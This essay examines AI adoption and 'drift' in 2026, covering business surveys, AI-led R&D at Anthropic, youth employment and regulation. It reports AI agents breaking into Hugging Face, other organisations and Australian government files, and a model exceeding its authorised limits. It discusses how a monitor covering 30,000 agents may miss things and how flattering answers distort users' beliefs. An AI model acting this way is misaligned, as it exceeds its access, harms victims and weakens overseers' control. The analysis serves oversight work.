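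Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had completed its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. Graduates of a business course are probably keener on new tools than most owners are, so the 86% is a poor estimate of AI use among small businesses in general. About three-quarters of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it, which suggests that AI often enters a workplace without anyone deciding what it should do there.

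All this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a technology can improve much faster than organisations adopt it. Except for the companies that develop AI, most firms could probably still give it up without much trouble, which leaves time for correction.

### AI inside an AI company

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as part of an effort to let the public follow its progress. The figure is based on a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" is the second-highest level, at which Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the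 work was at that level or the one below, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

The 26% figure is hard to check because Anthropic calculated it from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that companies have no standard method for measuring this. A systematic error in the ratings could make the level wrong while leaving the trend roughly right. The index also doesn't measure how well Anthropic would manage without Claude, since a company can hand over a quarter of its tasks and still have staff who know how to do all of them.

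METR concluded in an outside assessment in October that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A company can also speed up by hiring people and buying computing power, so the doubling doesn't measure how much Claude contributed.

Supervision at Anthropic depends on AI too. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 for the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw about 50 of them. That may be adequate if the automated checks are good at finding the cases that matter. But the low rate of blocked actions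 could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

Human checking also takes up a larger share of the time as everything else gets faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people reviewing code have become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose that a program takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI writes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 2.8 hours, and review goes from 20% of the time to 71%. Review is then the obvious thing to cut for a manager who wants to go faster still. Reverse adaptation could begin this way in AI development, with people shortening the checks to suit the speed of the machine.

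### How much the economy still needs people

Kulveit and colleagues propose that institutions serve people because they need them, an idea they call implicit alignment. If this is right, labour's share of income is worth watching. In US nonfarm businesses, pay and benefits averaged about 62% of output in the second half of the twentieth century. By late 2025 they were about 54%, the lowest since Bureau of Labor Statistics records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues give a figure of around 60%, but it covers the whole economy and uses a different definition.

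Most of the fall in labour's share of income came before 2015, so generative AI cannot have caused it. Economists blame import competition, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms that employ few people, among other things. A stable share would not be reassuring, because in the model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise for much of the transition to full automation and collapse only near the end. Labour's share is therefore a poor early warning, though it is a good record of how income was divided.

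Data on young workers may give an earlier one. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million people a month at American firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is

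1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was thus 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer beginners, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Losses were largest where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rose where they use it mainly for help.

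Iscenko and Millet (2026) reviewed an earlier version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which reported a 16% gap. They think the diagnosis is flawed and that AI probably didn't cause the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it did. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* summarizes their results and adds that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

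They also have some good answers. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so expensive credit does not explain it well. Exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the fall was probably not just the end of a pandemic hiring boom. AI seems a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

These data show no sign of mass unemployment from AI. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Tran reports that only 2% of American employers had cut jobs because of AI. In the survey of 6,000 firms, more than 90% reported no effect on employment between 2023 and 2025, and executives expected a fall of 0.7% over the next three years.

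The hiring gap could still make AI drift harder to correct. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers whose jobs rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers whose jobs rely on knowledge gained through practice. But experienced workers start as beginners, so if firms stop training beginners, in twenty years they may have too few people able to take work back from AI. The payroll data cannot show whether this will happen, and firms short of skilled staff might well start hiring beginners again.

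### Giving up judgement in private

Employment figures also leave out people who keep their jobs but let AI make their decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, the early 2026 study of this by researchers from Anthropic and two research groups, covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It used automated tools to find conversations that could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The study calls this disempowerment potential.

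Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the risk was higher in conversations about relationships and health. Some users asked the AI to write complete romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Even a low rate can affect many people, since ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users.

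In conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear. More vulnerable people might have started rating conversations, or people might have come to trust AI more.

Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average. This matters because past campaigns for correction needed people who knew they had been harmed. Dutch parents who had lost children to traffic could see the cause. A user pleased with a flattering answer has no reason to complain, and a company that trains its models on approval ratings may unintentionally make the problem worse.

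The study does not show how many people lost anything, because it examined conversations and mostly lacked data on what users did afterwards. It also did not measure people's influence over governments or the economy, and someone who takes a chatbot's bad advice about her marriage can still vote, strike and run a business.

### How fast companies noticed and stopped

The year's AI incidents were sudden failures rather than drift, but they show how long detection and response take when a harm is easy to recognise.

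In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The attack ended on the 13th, and Hugging Face made it public on the 16th. OpenAI says it found on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. Other cases took longer to become known. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April. According to SBS News, an OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government files in June, and the government learned of it only in September.

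So it took between a week and about three months for the company or someone outside it to learn what had happened. Conditions favoured detection in these cases because computers keep logs and a break-in has a victim, whereas a gradual loss of skill or influence leaves no comparable record.

OpenAI then paused or shelved work that was valuable to it. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run of that type until the 28th. In September, after another incident, it paused other work on its most capable models that involved outside tools. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

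These decisions are some evidence that a company can stop despite competition. OpenAI paused and kept its chief executive, although Russell has described chief executives who expect investors to fire anyone who pauses alone. However, the pauses were short or covered only some of OpenAI's work, and OpenAI itself decided when to restart.

Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In June the company called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide that every country could verify. The two positions are compatible if a company that stops alone just lets a less careful rival overtake it. Together, they make a pause depend on an agreement that does not exist. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported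 slowing down, while President Trump and other technology leaders pushed back.

### Rules and outside checks

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. By contrast, governments could compel companies to act on leaded petrol and CFCs.

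The European Union has that kind of power over AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge these powers. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under a comparable law in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. Over two years, METR's horizon would double almost four times even at the slowest of its three rates.

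EU lawmakers have delayed the rules that bear most directly on dependence on AI. These rules cover uses such as hiring, education and credit, and require that a person be able to oversee the system and override it. The National Law Review reported in July that they will apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives businesses more time to prepare, which may improve compliance, but also more time to build their procedures around systems that do not meet the rules.

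Officials need independent measurements to enforce any rule. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also says that governance, evaluation methods and data collection are struggling to keep up with AI.

METR's study of Anthropic is a step forward because an outside group got unusual access to a company's internal evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible if faster development is the danger, but without the evidence other researchers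 cannot check the reasoning, and METR says much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations. The arrangement is still far better than the one for leaded petrol, where the industry paid for most of the research.

### Why a model is easier to stop than a dependence

The 2026 response times of days or months are not directly comparable with the much longer correction lags of the past, which ran from 10 years for DDT on American crops to 101 years for asbestos in Britain. Those lags measure the time from a credible warning until people had mostly stopped a harmful practice, while the 2026 figures measure how long it took to discover an event or halt a project. If Christiano's 2019 essay was the first credible warning of AI drift, the lag for AI drift is seven years so far, and none of the pauses has ended it.

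Leaded petrol also had a quick pause, in 1925, in response to visible poisonings, but the slower harm to the public continued for another sixty years in the United States. OpenAI's pauses are likewise evidence of how a company treats an alarming failure, but little evidence of how anyone would treat a gradual harm that made money throughout.

Only one company had to decide to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers had never used it and could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so they lost nothing they already had. Undoing dependence on AI would involve thousands of employers, each of which would lose business if it acted alone. They would need people who still knew how to do the work, and some would have to redesign procedures they had built around AI. Withdrawing a single model would not force the change, since firms could switch to a rival's model or to one they had downloaded.

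There are early signs that firms would resist limits on AI. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* summarises a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78% of small businesses using AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth. The Chamber lobbies for business and the question is easy to agree with, but the answers still show that many owners would oppose government limits.

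Most firms are not yet dependent in the stronger sense. If only 15% of even Goldman Sachs's keen group have fully integrated AI, the rest could probably return to their old methods within months, because the people who used them are still there. This is the stage of the Collingridge dilemma when change is easy but the harm is uncertain. A government could require hospitals or public offices to keep trained staff and practise working without AI now, at a modest and fairly predictable cost. AI companies are already more dependent. Anthropic could still halt a training run tomorrow, but with 30,000 agents at work and people reading about 50 transcripts a week, putting people back in charge of the checking would be much harder.
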